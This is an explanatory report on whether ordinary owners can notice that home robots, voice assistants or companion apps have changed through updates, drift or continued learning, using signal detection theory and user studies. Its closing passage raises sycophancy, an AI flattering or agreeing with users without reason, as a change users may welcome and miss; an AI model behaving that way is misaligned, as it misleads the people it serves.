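# How Ordinary Owners Could Notice That a Consumer AI Device Has Changed

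## How home robots, assistants and companion apps change after purchase

A consumer AI device is a home robot, voice assistant, AI toy, chat assistant or companion app in private use. Companion apps offer an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. The term includes chat assistants and companion apps, which have no hardware of their own, because they change in much the same ways as robots do. The owner is the private person who uses the product or is responsible for it (for most toys, a parent) and who has no technical training in AI.

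Home robots, assistants and companion apps keep changing after purchase. *Matic Release Notes* (Mathews, 2026) lists 27 numbered releases for the Matic robot vacuum between 2 March and 8 September 2026, or about one a week. Some changed only the phone app, not the robot. Others changed how the robot turns, mops, docks or steers around socks and cables, and one in August added voice control. An owner who wants to know whether the robot has changed since last month therefore has to consider several kinds of change.

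### Where a change can enter

The most familiar way these devices change is through updates to their firmware, the software stored on the device. Makers send updates over the internet, and they usually install without the owner seeing it happen. Dyson recommends that owners of its 360 Vis Nav robot vacuum turn on automatic updates, which run while the robot is docked, inactive and connected to Wi-Fi.

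Voice assistants and chat assistants do much of their work on remote servers. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a recording of each request to Alexa goes to Amazon's cloud, where the company processes it to respond. A speaker's answers can therefore change overnight without any change to the speaker itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes to such hosted systems into three layers.

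The model layer is the trained network. A provider can train it further, distil it into a smaller network that imitates it, or quantize it, which means storing its numbers at lower precision so that it costs less to run. The provider can do much of this without changing the brand name. "GPT-5" is the name of a product line, which Abraham and Bucknall distinguish from a snapshot, one fixed version of a model. An app can keep the same name for a year while its maker replaces one snapshot with another.

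The system layer surrounds the model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first word), the safety filters that block or flag certain content, the documents and tools the model can use, and the amount of computation available for an answer. It also includes routing, the rules that send one request to a large model and another to a small one. Changes to this layer don't alter the model itself, but they can still affect users drastically, as when the maker of the companion app Replika blocked erotic role-play in 2023.

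The surface layer is the app or other interface through which people use the model. A model may behave differently in a company's chat app than in the interface the company sells to programmers, and a provider can switch models in the middle of a session.

Abraham and Bucknall deal with hosted models, so their scheme does not cover firmware. It also omits some other ways a device can change that matter in a home, such as through stored memories. Amazon advertises that Alexa+, the generative-AI version of its assistant, can remember that one person loves pizza, a daughter is vegetarian and a partner is gluten-free, and can use this when it suggests a restaurant. These stored facts change the suggestion, even though the model may be the same as before.

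Retraining on the owner's use goes further because it changes the model itself. Both are forms of continued learning, meaning adaptation after purchase based on an owner's use, and they are hard to tell apart from the outside. Sony tells buyers in *Getting to know aibo* that the robot dog's personality and behavior change with the way its owner treats it, so one aibo may grow clingy and another wild. Fatmi's *EBO Max review* (2026) similarly presents it as a selling point that a family robot learns more the longer its owner uses it. An owner can also reset an aibo, which erases its memories and everything it has learned. Sony's *Help Guide* warns that these cannot be restored.

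A device can also lose abilities when its owner stops paying for a subscription. Echo speakers have no free version of Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, and Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* says access ends when the Prime membership or paid plan ends. Raising an aibo also requires a paid cloud service, which stores what the robot dog has learned and delivers its software updates.

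### Capability change and behavior change

A capability change alters what a product can do. On 13 August 2026, for example, the maker of the Matic robot vacuum began rolling out a firmware release that added voice and gesture control, called Matic Cues. Owners could now say "Hey Matic" and tell the robot to clean the kitchen, follow them, or clean a spot they were pointing at. Davis (2026) tried the feature for a few days for *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now* and got the robot to vacuum one room and mop another as a single job, which the app had never allowed. The robot was worse at following him than at this cleaning job, and tended to lose him at corners or lock on to chair legs.

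According to The Star's *US robot vacuum maker one-ups China rivals with voice commands* (2026), a US company's robot vacuum had contained microphones since it first shipped, but they were inactive until a release two years later added voice commands. Owners who did not know about the microphones had no reason to expect their vacuum to start responding to speech.

Cues, Matic's new voice and gesture control, is easy to notice once it is in use. The robot's microphones stay off until the owner taps a button in the app to try Cues (Mathews, 2026, *How does Matic Cues voice & gesture control handle my data?*). After that, a person who says "Hey Matic" hears a chime, and the robot turns to face them while its screen lights up blue with the word "Listening…". Turning Cues off in the settings turns the microphones off again.

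The processing is harder to see. Three models on the robot detect the wake phrase, work out where the voice came from and recognize hand gestures. A fourth, Google's Gemini, interprets the command on a server. Davis knew of no earlier Matic feature that needed an internet connection. Since August, a change that Google makes to Gemini could alter how the vacuum carries out an order without changing the firmware number.

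A behavior change alters what a product tends to do, whether or not its abilities have changed. In its 28 April 2026 release, Matic increased the distance its robot keeps from pet waste, which the robot could already detect and avoid. A household with a dog might occasionally find a slightly larger patch of unswept floor, while one without pets would probably never notice the change.

Owners can't always tell the two kinds of change apart. Mathews reports that detection of pet waste became about twice as reliable at the end of August, and that a release a week later made the robot less likely to mistake harmless patches for waste. An owner sees only whether the robot swerves, and more swerving could come from sharper recognition or from a more cautious setting. An owner who never taps the button for Cues will see no change in behavior at all, even though the robot has a new ability.

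### Silent updates, drift and update opacity

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed change to a safety filter qualifies even if the model stays the same. When they scored nine model providers, they applied a stricter test, which required a disclosure to tie the change to a named version and a date. They found no provider that lets outsiders verify which version it is serving.

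An update is therefore "silent" if it is missing from the public record, even if owners notice the change. The wider margin around pet waste was not a silent update because it appears in the release notes, though many owners will never have read that line.

Amazon told users about the move to Alexa+. *Amazon has started automatically upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (Bonifield, 2026) reported in January 2026 that Prime members were receiving the new assistant without having asked for it, along with a message that they could go back by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". But one announcement can cover several changes. Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word.

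Unlike an upgrade of this sort, drift builds up gradually and has no specific date. (Abraham and Bucknall use the word more loosely, for any measurable change in behavior under an unchanged version name.) Whether a product drifts depends partly on how its maker updates it. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes conventional updating, in which developers step in occasionally when someone flags a problem, and dynamic updating, in which they monitor performance constantly but still issue separate updates. Under continuous updating, new data routinely flow back into the model. This arrangement is the most likely to produce drift, and a growing store of memories can have a similar effect. The owner of an aibo that has turned clingy over a year has no clear before and after to compare.

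Copies of one product can also become different from each other. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) argues that if each hospital's copy of a medical AI system learns from that hospital's patients, the copies diverge until the same data are likely to produce different outputs at two sites. Hatherley adds that this happens only if the copies learn separately, from different data or from the same data in a different order; copies that pool their learning stay alike.

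Two aibos kept by different families will come to behave differently by design, and two identical speakers will behave differently if only one household pays for Alexa+. This limits what an owner can learn from a neighbor's device, because a difference may mean that one device has just changed or only that the two have had different histories.

An owner may be sure that a product has changed without knowing why. Update opacity means that people cannot explain why the same input gives a different output after an update. Hatherley coined the term with experts such as doctors in mind. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends it to lay users and to changes outside the model, such as changes to the interface or to how the system prepares its data. Update opacity can occur because nobody has recorded the relevant information in a usable form, or because the user cannot get the record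 at all or in time. It can also occur when the information reaches the user but is too technical, detailed or abstract to be useful.

Hatherley thinks tools that explain an AI system's outputs do little to help, because they explain only the current version, not how it differs from the last one. He expects the problem to be worst for people who know a system well and trust it, since their expectations are based on the earlier version. If this also holds in the home, long-time owners will have the most to relearn, even though they have the most experience to compare against.

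### Six sources of signals

A signal is anything an owner can perceive that is more likely if the product has changed than if it has not. Owners can draw signals from six sources:

- Their own experience of the product, such as a vacuum that gets stuck where it used to pass.
- Cues on the device, meaning lights, sounds and version labels. Most lights show only the present state. On Google's home devices, pulsing lights mark the few seconds in which the microphone now stays open after an answer, according to Gadget Hacks' *Gemini for Google Home Update*. They point to a change only for someone who remembers that the microphone used to close. A version label does record a change, but not what it consisted of.
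- Notices from the maker: emails, messages on the phone, release notes.
- Other users, in the household or on forums and review pages.
- Tests, in which someone puts the same request to the product at different times and compares the results, by hand or with software.
- News and incident reports.

These sources often draw on one another. In the autumn of 2026, users reported on Reddit that Alexa+ had started saying "lalala", sometimes singing it, often for several minutes. Amazon then told the news site Android Authority that it knew of the bug, and Schwuchow (2026) covered the story for German readers in *Amazon Alexa+ und der seltsame „lalala“-Bug*.

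That change was easy to notice because minutes of "lalala" are clearly abnormal. Owners usually face something closer to the problem described in a short thread on Dyson's community forum. One owner wrote that a robot vacuum had got stuck five times since a new release, against things as simple as a wall, after no stoppages before. Another had the same trouble, particularly under furniture. The thread also includes a request for the release notes and a guess, based on the version number, that the release only fixed bugs. Dyson confirmed that it was a minor update with bug fixes and stability improvements. The owners had compared experiences, knew the version number and had a reply from Dyson, but they still could not tell whether the update had caused the stoppages.

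## Why one owner has trouble telling a change from chance

The owners on Dyson's forum have trouble spotting a change partly because robot vacuums get stuck now and then even when nobody has changed them, so one bad week is weak evidence. Psychologists analyze such judgments with signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and research on perception in the early 1950s. It applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of situation apart on uncertain evidence. Examples in Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) include faint tones, guilty defendants and faulty goods on a production line.

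### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

An owner might ask herself every Sunday whether her robot vacuum has changed that week. A yes is a hit if the robot has changed and a false alarm if it has not. She bases her answer on an overall impression of how oddly the robot has behaved, including stoppages, missed corners and strange noises. That impression varies from week to week even when the robot has not changed. A real change makes it stronger on average, but an unchanged robot will seem odder in some weeks than a changed one does in others.

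The owner answers yes when the impression passes some threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. If her criterion is low, she reports a change at the slightest oddity, so she catches most changes but raises many false alarms. A higher criterion reduces the false alarms but makes her miss many changes.

Sensitivity is a separate matter. It depends on how far apart the two ranges of impressions lie, and its usual measure is

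d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the person cannot tell change from no change at all. A second number, c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2, describes the criterion. It is negative for people who lean toward yes and positive for people who lean toward no.

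Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why memory needs to be measured separately from readiness to say yes. In his example, one person taking a memory test recognizes 84% of the faces she saw earlier and wrongly "recognizes" 16% of the new ones. Another recognizes 98% of the old faces but also 50% of the new ones. The first gives the right answer 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′, a measure of how well they tell old faces from new, of about 2. They remember equally well, but the second says yes more readily. Similarly, one owner may suspect updates often and another rarely, without either being better at noticing them.

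Hits alone therefore prove little, because a person who said yes to every face in a memory test would get all the old ones right without remembering any of them. Similarly, an owner who complains every week will complain after every change, whether or not they noticed it. To find out whether people can notice changes, researchers also need to ask them when nothing has changed. Wixted calls failing to test both situations a surprisingly common mistake in research.

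More vigilance doesn't solve the owner's problem either, since it only lowers the criterion. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap, which for an owner means getting better evidence. They also describe a compromise adopted by radiologists, who used to disagree about the same X-rays partly because their criteria differed. The radiologists learned to check all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. An owner could likewise write down anything odd, and blame an update only if it happens again.

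### How many commands it takes

Suppose a speaker misunderstood 2% of commands before an update and 4% after it. The failure rate has doubled, but an owner who gives ten commands a day would go from an average of one misunderstanding every five days to two.

Let the owner know the old rate exactly and keep a perfect score. She is willing to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the change. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for checking whether a product line has become more defective, and it fits this case too:

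N = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / 0.02]² ≈ 390

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detecting the rise. The 0.02 in the denominator is the size of the rise. So the owner needs about 390 commands, or 39 days. In that time she should expect about 8 misunderstandings at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and should conclude that something has changed if she counts 13 or more. A correction that NIST also gives raises the number of commands to about 440. If the speaker received a release about once a week, as the Matic robot vacuum does, five more would arrive before she had her answer.

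Hardly any owner knows the old rate, so she would have to estimate it with one count before the update and compare it with another count after. The formula in *Two Proportions Sample Size Calculator*, with the same 5% and 80%, gives about 900 commands for each count, or six months of use in all. She would have to start counting three months before an update she may not know is coming.

These numbers depend heavily on the size of the change, so one household can detect a large deterioration quickly but tends to miss a moderate one. A rise from 2% to 3% would take about 1,400 commands to detect, even if the owner knew the old rate. If the rate jumped to 20%, two misunderstandings within 14 commands would be enough to raise the alarm, and the owner would have an 80% chance of seeing them within a day and a half.

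The maker is in a much better position. Thirty-nine households giving ten commands a day produce 390 commands daily. With 10,000 speakers in use, the daily number of misunderstandings would go from about 2,000 to about 4,000, while chance alone typically moves it by about 44. The maker also knows when it sent out the update and which speakers have it. Its one handicap is that its servers cannot directly detect misunderstandings, so it has to infer them from signs such as a request repeated straight away. Outsiders can gain some of the maker's advantage with software that repeatedly sends a product the same requests and runs statistical tests on the answers.

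### Why most suspicions are wrong when changes are rare

If real changes are uncommon, even an owner with fairly good judgment will be wrong most of the times she suspects one. Suppose a real change happens in 5% of weeks, and she reports 60% of those changes but also raises a false alarm in 20% of ordinary weeks. Over 100 weeks, she catches 3 of the 5 changes and raises 19 false alarms in the other 95 weeks. Only 3 of her 22 suspicions, or about 14%, are correct.

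Her sensitivity (d′) is 1.1, so her impressions do carry information. If she became stricter at the same sensitivity and cut her false alarms to 5% of ordinary weeks, the share of changes she notices would fall to about 29%. Most of her suspicions would still be wrong, with about 23% correct.

An owner's reports of change are much more reliable for a product that changes often. If half of all weeks brought a real change, the original owner, with her 60% hits and 20% false alarms, would be right three out of four times when she reported one. This depends on what counts as a change, since a robot vacuum may get a release every week while few of those releases affect what it does in a particular home.

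Outside information also helps in this way. An email about an update, or a neighbor with the same complaint, makes it more probable that the device changed that week. The same odd behavior is then better evidence of a change, even though the owner is no better at perceiving one.

### Random outputs and a changing home

The figure of 390 commands assumes that every command has the same chance of failing. Real products and homes vary more than that. Chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the same snapshot can answer the same question differently. A single strange answer is therefore almost no evidence of a change. In terms of signal detection theory, this randomness spreads out the owner's impressions whether or not the device has changed. If the spread doubles while the average effect of a change stays the same, d′ falls by half.

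Changed inputs are harder to deal with, because counting for longer doesn't remove them. A speaker might misunderstand 1% of commands in a quiet week and 3% in a week with guests and a loud television. That difference is as large as the effect of the update in the example. In December, a robot vacuum has to work around wet boots and extra cables in darker rooms. If changes like these coincide with a release, the owner will record a real rise in failures that the release did not cause.

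An owner can ask a chat assistant an old question again, but she can't recreate the living room floor that her robot vacuum cleaned in October. Owners also adapt to their devices. Someone whose command to a smart speaker fails will often rephrase it, and after a few weeks her new phrasing may hide the speaker's decline.

Ordinary software updates often come with a visible change, such as a moved button or a new menu. An update to an AI model may alter its behavior only subtly and provide no clear cue. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) make this point in *What Lies Beneath?* when introducing their experiment on whether people matching old photographs could tell that the face-recognition model had changed.

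### Sudden changes and slow ones

When a device drifts, there is no clear before and after, which all these comparisons rely on. Frey and Whitney (2026) demonstrated the problem in vision in *Slow change blindness from serial dependence*, where they showed people a cartoon couch that slowly changed color. In one experiment, only 43 of 198 viewers (21.7%) said they had noticed a change. When viewers picked out the couch's color, they tended to choose an earlier one, and the error grew as the change went on.

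Memory is of limited help. Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, tested people who had missed a color change lasting 16 seconds. These people remembered the most recent colors precisely, but only briefly. They also had a longer-lasting memory, but it was too coarse to distinguish the stages of the change. Comparing the two memories would not have revealed the change.

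The owner of an aibo that has slowly become clingy seems to face a similar comparison, although colors that shift over seconds are only an analogy for a device that shifts over months. She remembers yesterday's behavior well, but it was nearly the same as today's, and she remembers last year's different behavior only in outline.

Evidence from work with automated aids is closer to the owner's situation. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalyzed experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser whose reliability changed without warning. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates followed its true reliability, but with a lag, and they reacted strongly to its latest success or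 failure.

The model that fitted best overall works with a running estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how quickly people learn. The model keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and switches to the fast one after a big enough surprise. For the slow estimate, each group's average α was between 0.01 and 0.04.

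At an α of 0.03, people close half of any gap between their estimate and the truth in about 23 uses. If the speaker's misunderstandings jump from 2% to 4% overnight, the owner's estimate is at first 2 percentage points too low, so she has a short time in which she could notice the change. If the same rise takes six months, or 1,800 commands, her estimate rises along with the true rate and trails it by only about 0.04 of a percentage point, which makes the change much harder to notice. This example is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the students dealt with an adviser that made far more mistakes than this speaker, and they were told after every use whether its advice was right.

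Some people fail to adjust even to a sudden change. When the adviser's reliability dropped from 90% to 70% for 40 ships, 47% of the students whom Strickland and colleagues could clearly match to one model were best fitted by a model in which people learn nothing. The share was 26% when reliability dropped to 50%, and 4% when it dropped to 30%. Some of these students may not have been trying. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants' trust in an automated aid also did not follow its changing reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance.

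Ferrario and Hatherley worry about expectations stuck at an earlier version. This is the opposite of a moving baseline, but one person can have both. An owner's general sense of how good the speaker is may shift along with its performance, while she keeps trusting it with the same jobs.

### When a better version breaks what used to work

Those habits make some changes much easier to notice than the failure rate suggests. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) propose a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned to rely on. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so an update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

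Suppose an assistant can do 900 out of 1,000 tasks before an update and 930 after it, but 45 of the original 900 now fail. Then 855 still work, and 75 of the 100 that used to fail now work. Accuracy has risen by three percentage points, and the compatibility score is 855/900, or 95%. The maker can truthfully announce an improvement even though the product has become worse for an owner who depended on one of the 45 tasks.

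Losses are easier to notice than gains. People keep using the functions that work and tend to give up on those that don't, so the 45 losses affect tasks that someone may be using every day, while many of the 75 gains affect tasks that owners stopped trying long ago. If an owner regularly uses a random 20 of the 900 working tasks, the chance that at least one of them breaks is about two in three, or lower if the maker takes special care over popular tasks. The owner also needs only a few attempts, rather than 390 commands, to tell that a task that always worked now always fails.

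Bansal and colleagues also tested how incompatible updates affect people who work with an AI system. They hired online workers to sort boxes into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned a worker 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

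After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers received a version that was right 85% of the time. If the new version made errors only in some of the cases where the old one had, such as small blue squares, their scores improved. If it made errors in cases the old one had gotten right, their scores fell below those of workers who had kept the less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. The workers saw the result of every decision, which few owners do. The experiment measured their earnings, not whether they realized that Marvin had changed, so it is evidence that updates that introduce new errors do harm, but only indirect evidence that people notice them.

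Retraining can easily produce such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then trained new ones on 5,000. In predicting hospital deaths, one type of model improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a standard measure of accuracy, but its compatibility score was only 40%, meaning that the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Compatibility scores for the other combinations of model and task ranged from 53% to 76%. Most updates to a finished product are probably less drastic than a 25-fold increase in training data, so these figures are a warning rather than an estimate for home devices.

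Developers can reduce the problem by adding an extra penalty during training for errors on cases that the old version handled correctly. Up to a point, this reduces accuracy only slightly. Ferrario and Hatherley mention update compatibility as one promising response to update opacity. But if no familiar task breaks, the owner loses the most obvious sign that the product has changed.

### Changes that leave no mark until they matter

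Daily use will reveal a change that affects nearly every session, such as a new voice or a companion app that now refuses to discuss a familiar subject. It may also reveal that the device can no longer do a task the owner relies on. Other changes have no visible effect in a given home. For example, a Matic owner who never turns on voice control can't detect that new ability, so her d′ for it is zero wherever she sets her criterion for reporting a change.

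A rare dangerous action is the most worrying case. Suppose an update gives a home robot a 1 in 10,000 chance, on each command, of doing something that could injure someone. At ten commands a day, the owner has a 69% chance of seeing no incident in a year. Even then, after 3,650 commands without an incident, she could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about 1 in 1,200.

Her first sign of the fault may well be the accident itself. In a fleet of 100,000 such robots, the same fault would cause about 100 incidents on the first day, so most owners would be far more likely to learn about it from the maker, a forum or the news than from their own robot.

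## Experiments in which people were not told how the AI differed

These calculations describe what an attentive owner could notice in principle. To find out what people actually notice, researchers have to let them use an AI before and after a change and ask whether it has changed. They also have to ask the same question when nothing has changed. Few experiments do all of this. In most research on flattering chatbots, each participant uses a single version, and researchers compare what separate groups think of theirs. That can show that the difference between two versions affects people, but not whether someone would notice one version replacing the other.

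### Two face-recognition models behind the same screen

The most direct test comes from Mohanty and colleagues, who imitated the search page of Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website that helps people identify sitters in American Civil War portraits. They recruited 252 people online and gave each of them eight searches. In each search, participants saw a portrait and a face-recognition model's ranked list of similar faces, and looked for other photos of the same person. Software randomly chose either a 2017 Microsoft model or its 2021 successor. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search, for a total of 1,764 judgments.

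Participants were right 48.87% of the time. They caught 56.98% of the real switches. When the model had stayed the same, they recognized this only 38.38% of the time, which means that they reported a switch in the other 61.62% of cases. With these figures as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, sensitivity and criterion come to:

d′ = z(0.5698) − z(0.6162) ≈ 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12

c = −(0.18 + 0.30) / 2 = −0.24

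The negative c suggests that participants leaned toward answering "changed" whether or not the model had changed. This is a simpler explanation than Mohanty and colleagues' description of them as better at identifying changes than at noticing that the model had stayed the same. The percentages imply that the model had switched in about 56% of the comparisons, so a participant who always answered "changed" would have been right about 56% of the time, more often than the real participants were.

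The safest reading is that participants could not tell a switch from no switch. Taken literally, a d′ below zero means that people were slightly less likely to report a switch when one had happened. But a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in 20 even if all 1,764 answers were independent, and they were not, because each person gave seven.

This is surprising because the 2017 model returned 378 faces per search on average and the 2021 model only 20. When participants made their judgment, the page showed them the number of results and the time taken for both searches. For some participants, the researchers also slowed one model by 12 seconds. Participants relied on how accurate the results seemed to them, and neither the number of results nor the waiting time predicted whether they thought the model had changed.

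One likely reason is that the portrait usually changed too. Each participant worked with seven portraits, only one of which came up twice, once with each model. A drop from several hundred faces to a dozen could mean a new model, or just an unusual face. Participants also never learned whether their last answer had been right, so they had no way to discover that the number of results was a good clue, and they did not improve over the seven comparisons. One participant thought the AI was the same because two matches had turned up again. Another thought a new model was focusing on ethnic features, although the model had not changed.

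An owner at home is in some ways worse off than these participants, who knew a switch was possible and had to consider it after every search. But she may have used her device for years, while they had only a few searches to learn what was normal.

Participants could not identify the switches, but the switches affected their ratings and how they worked. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the accuracy of the newer model at 34 on average and that of the older one at 18. With the newer model they scrolled through about 12 fewer results and spent 17 seconds less on each search. They also found 63% of the correct matches in the results, compared with 56% with the older model. Believing that the model had switched made almost no difference to how they worked. An owner might also find a product better this month and use it differently without suspecting an update.

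### What ten regular users made of the new model

After the real website added the newer model, Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten of its regular users for two weeks. These users knew which model was new, but not how it differed. They could press a button to switch between the two models' results for the same portrait, and each kept a diary about ten portraits.

In these conditions people did see the difference in the number of results. One wrote that the old model had returned 574 faces and the new one 17. Because the portrait was the same, only the model could explain the gap. The users in the diary study also had more experience than the people recruited online, and they knew which results came from which model, so the fixed portrait may not fully explain why they noticed. Still, the comparison suggests that people use an obvious clue much better when they can give the old and new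 versions the same input. Owners of robot vacuums and speakers can rarely do this, since an update usually replaces the old version.

The users knew that the model was new but not what had changed, and they came up with theories that contradicted one another. One thought that the new model relied mainly on the eyes and the shape of the nose, another that it checked hairstyle first, and a third that it relied mainly on facial hair. Two suspected that the old model gave weight to hats. One concluded that the new model could read words written on the photos. Some found the old model slower, although both took the same time to return results and the old one returned more.

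They also disagreed about which model was better. Seven of the ten generally preferred the new one. They chose the new model for 54 portraits, the old one for 27 and both for 19. One user enjoyed the old model more because the right face might be far down its long list. Even with a label, a side-by-side comparison and long experience, these people still faced update opacity, because they could see that the same portrait now gave different results but could only guess why.

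### Better or worse is easier to judge than same or different

People do better at judging whether a system's performance has improved or declined. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 people check the work of a simulated system that drew boxes around faces in photos, using answers the researchers had prepared by hand. Over three rounds of 30 photos, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 errors in total, so only the timing of the errors differed.

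At the end, participants used a five-point scale to rate how the system had changed. On average, the improving group gave the most favorable ratings and the declining group the least favorable, and all the differences between the three groups were statistically significant. Participants sensed improvement more easily than decline. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the improving group would give a more favorable rating than a random person from the unchanged group about 83% of the time. A person from the unchanged group would give a more favorable rating than one from the declining group only about 64% of the time.

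Although this study compares groups, it tests whether people notice a change, which most of the chatbot experiments discussed below do not. Each participant experienced either a change or no change, and then had to say what had happened.

The task was also much easier than an owner's. Participants decided for every photo whether the system was right, and anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face. The change was large, from 3 errors per 30-photo round to 9 in the declining group. A person who knows the old error rate would need only about 20 photos to detect a rise from 10% to 30%, according to the formula that gave 390 commands for the speaker.

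These results fit those from the portrait searches better than they first seem to. The people who could not tell when the face-recognition model had switched still rated the newer one as more accurate. People may be reasonably good at sensing how well something works but poor at inferring from this that it has been replaced.

In the 2020 experiment, people who had watched the system improve did not trust it significantly more than people who had watched it get worse. Having to correct its mistakes had a larger effect. The participants who redrew the wrong boxes themselves, about half of the total, trusted the system less and considered it less accurate than the others did, whether it was improving or getting worse. The researchers suspect that the work of correcting an error makes it easier to remember. If so, an owner who repeats every misunderstood command may come to think less of her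 smart speaker than an owner who gives up, even if both speakers work equally well.

### Changes that never happened

A later paper by the same team, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), reports three experiments in which the system was right 80% of the time in every round. In the first, 107 people checked boxes around faces, as before. Their estimates of the system's accuracy were lower after the third round than after the first.

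In the second experiment, 144 people checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had influenced it most. This time, people's estimates of its accuracy rose from each round to the next. The later passages may simply have made a better impression, so the third experiment, with 94 students, presented the rounds in every possible order. The students also thought the program was more accurate at the end than at the beginning.

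People perceived a decline in one task and an improvement in another, although neither system had changed. Telling people that the system was learning does not explain these perceptions, because it made no significant difference in the image task, and people in the text tasks who were told nothing about learning also saw an improvement.

Honeycutt and his co-authors think that the kind of error matters. A box around a tree is plainly wrong, and such mistakes may accumulate in memory. The choice of the five words that best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, and people may gradually come to agree with the program's choices. This is a hypothesis, since the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the number of items per round. The decline in the image task was small, and two of that experiment's four groups come from the 2020 study.

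The 2026 paper also states that varying the accuracy produced no significant findings in 2020. That is true for trust, but the 2020 paper reports a large effect on perceived change. The two sets of results may help to explain each other. If a steady system already seems to be getting worse, a real decline stands out less, which could be why people in 2020 were better at sensing improvement than decline.

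The experiments show how owners could come to believe a device has changed when it has not been updated. A vacuum that gets stuck or a speaker that plays the wrong song makes obvious errors, so its owner might feel that it is getting worse when it is not. A chat assistant whose answers are open to argument might seem to be getting better. However, the sessions lasted only 11 to 24 minutes on average, and nobody has shown that these impressions keep growing over months of use.

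### A robot that forgot what people had taught it

Robots are almost absent from this research. The exception is *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), which is closer to life with a home robot because the study ran for weeks. Sixty students each visited a laboratory five times, usually several days apart, to teach household objects to Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. On each visit they showed it five new objects, typed in their names, and then asked it to point to objects it had learned.

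The students did not know that the robot could use any of three learning methods. One method trained the robot only on the latest objects, so it forgot the earlier ones. The share of objects it found fell from about 50% in the first session to 30% in the second and 25% after that. A second method, designed to prevent forgetting, kept the share at about 50% throughout. The third retrained the robot on everything it had seen. With this method, the share began at 60% and dropped to about 45% from the third session on.

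In this experiment, continued learning made the robot lose ability in front of the person who had taught it. But Ayub and colleagues did not ask the students whether the robot had changed. After every session, they measured trust, ease of use and the effort of working with the robot. In the first and last sessions, they also measured how competent, warm or unsettling it seemed.

The forgetful robot did worse on several of these measures. Trust in it fell from 2.5 to 1.5 on a five-point scale, and its usability score fell from 73 to 59 out of 100. In the last session, students rated its competence 3.3 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 for the other two versions. Effort, warmth and discomfort hardly differed.

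The ratings tracked smaller changes less well. The robot that retrained on everything lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, but trust in it did not fall significantly. Trust in the steady robot fell significantly between the first and fourth sessions, although the robot performed as well as ever. With 20 students per method, a moderate drop in trust could easily go undetected, so the first result is only weak evidence that nobody sensed the decline in accuracy. It does fit the earlier calculation that one person will soon notice a collapse but may miss a moderate deterioration.

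Some students also saw less of the forgetting than they could have. In the later sessions, many of those with the forgetful robot tested it more on new objects, which it could still find, than on old ones. Owners could likewise miss a loss if they stop asking a device for things it used to do.

A companion paper examined the teaching itself. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, analyzed 200 sessions with 40 people, apparently from the same study, half of whom had the forgetful robot. On the whole, people did not teach it differently from the robot that remembered. Only 6 of the 40 ever went back to an object from an earlier session and taught it again. (The paper's discussion puts this at 45%, which is in fact the share who retaught an object within the same session.)

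People who had programmed robots before were an exception, and by the last session they were showing the forgetful robot each object about 11 times, compared with 3 times for everyone else, perhaps to make up for its poor performance. The groups were small, and the extra teaching did not make the robot measurably more accurate. Owners without technical training resemble the other participants, who saw the robot fail more and more often but kept teaching it as before.

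### Chatbots that agree more

Users can see when a device forgets things. An increase in sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user without good reason, can be harder to notice because users may welcome it and it need not affect what the AI can do.

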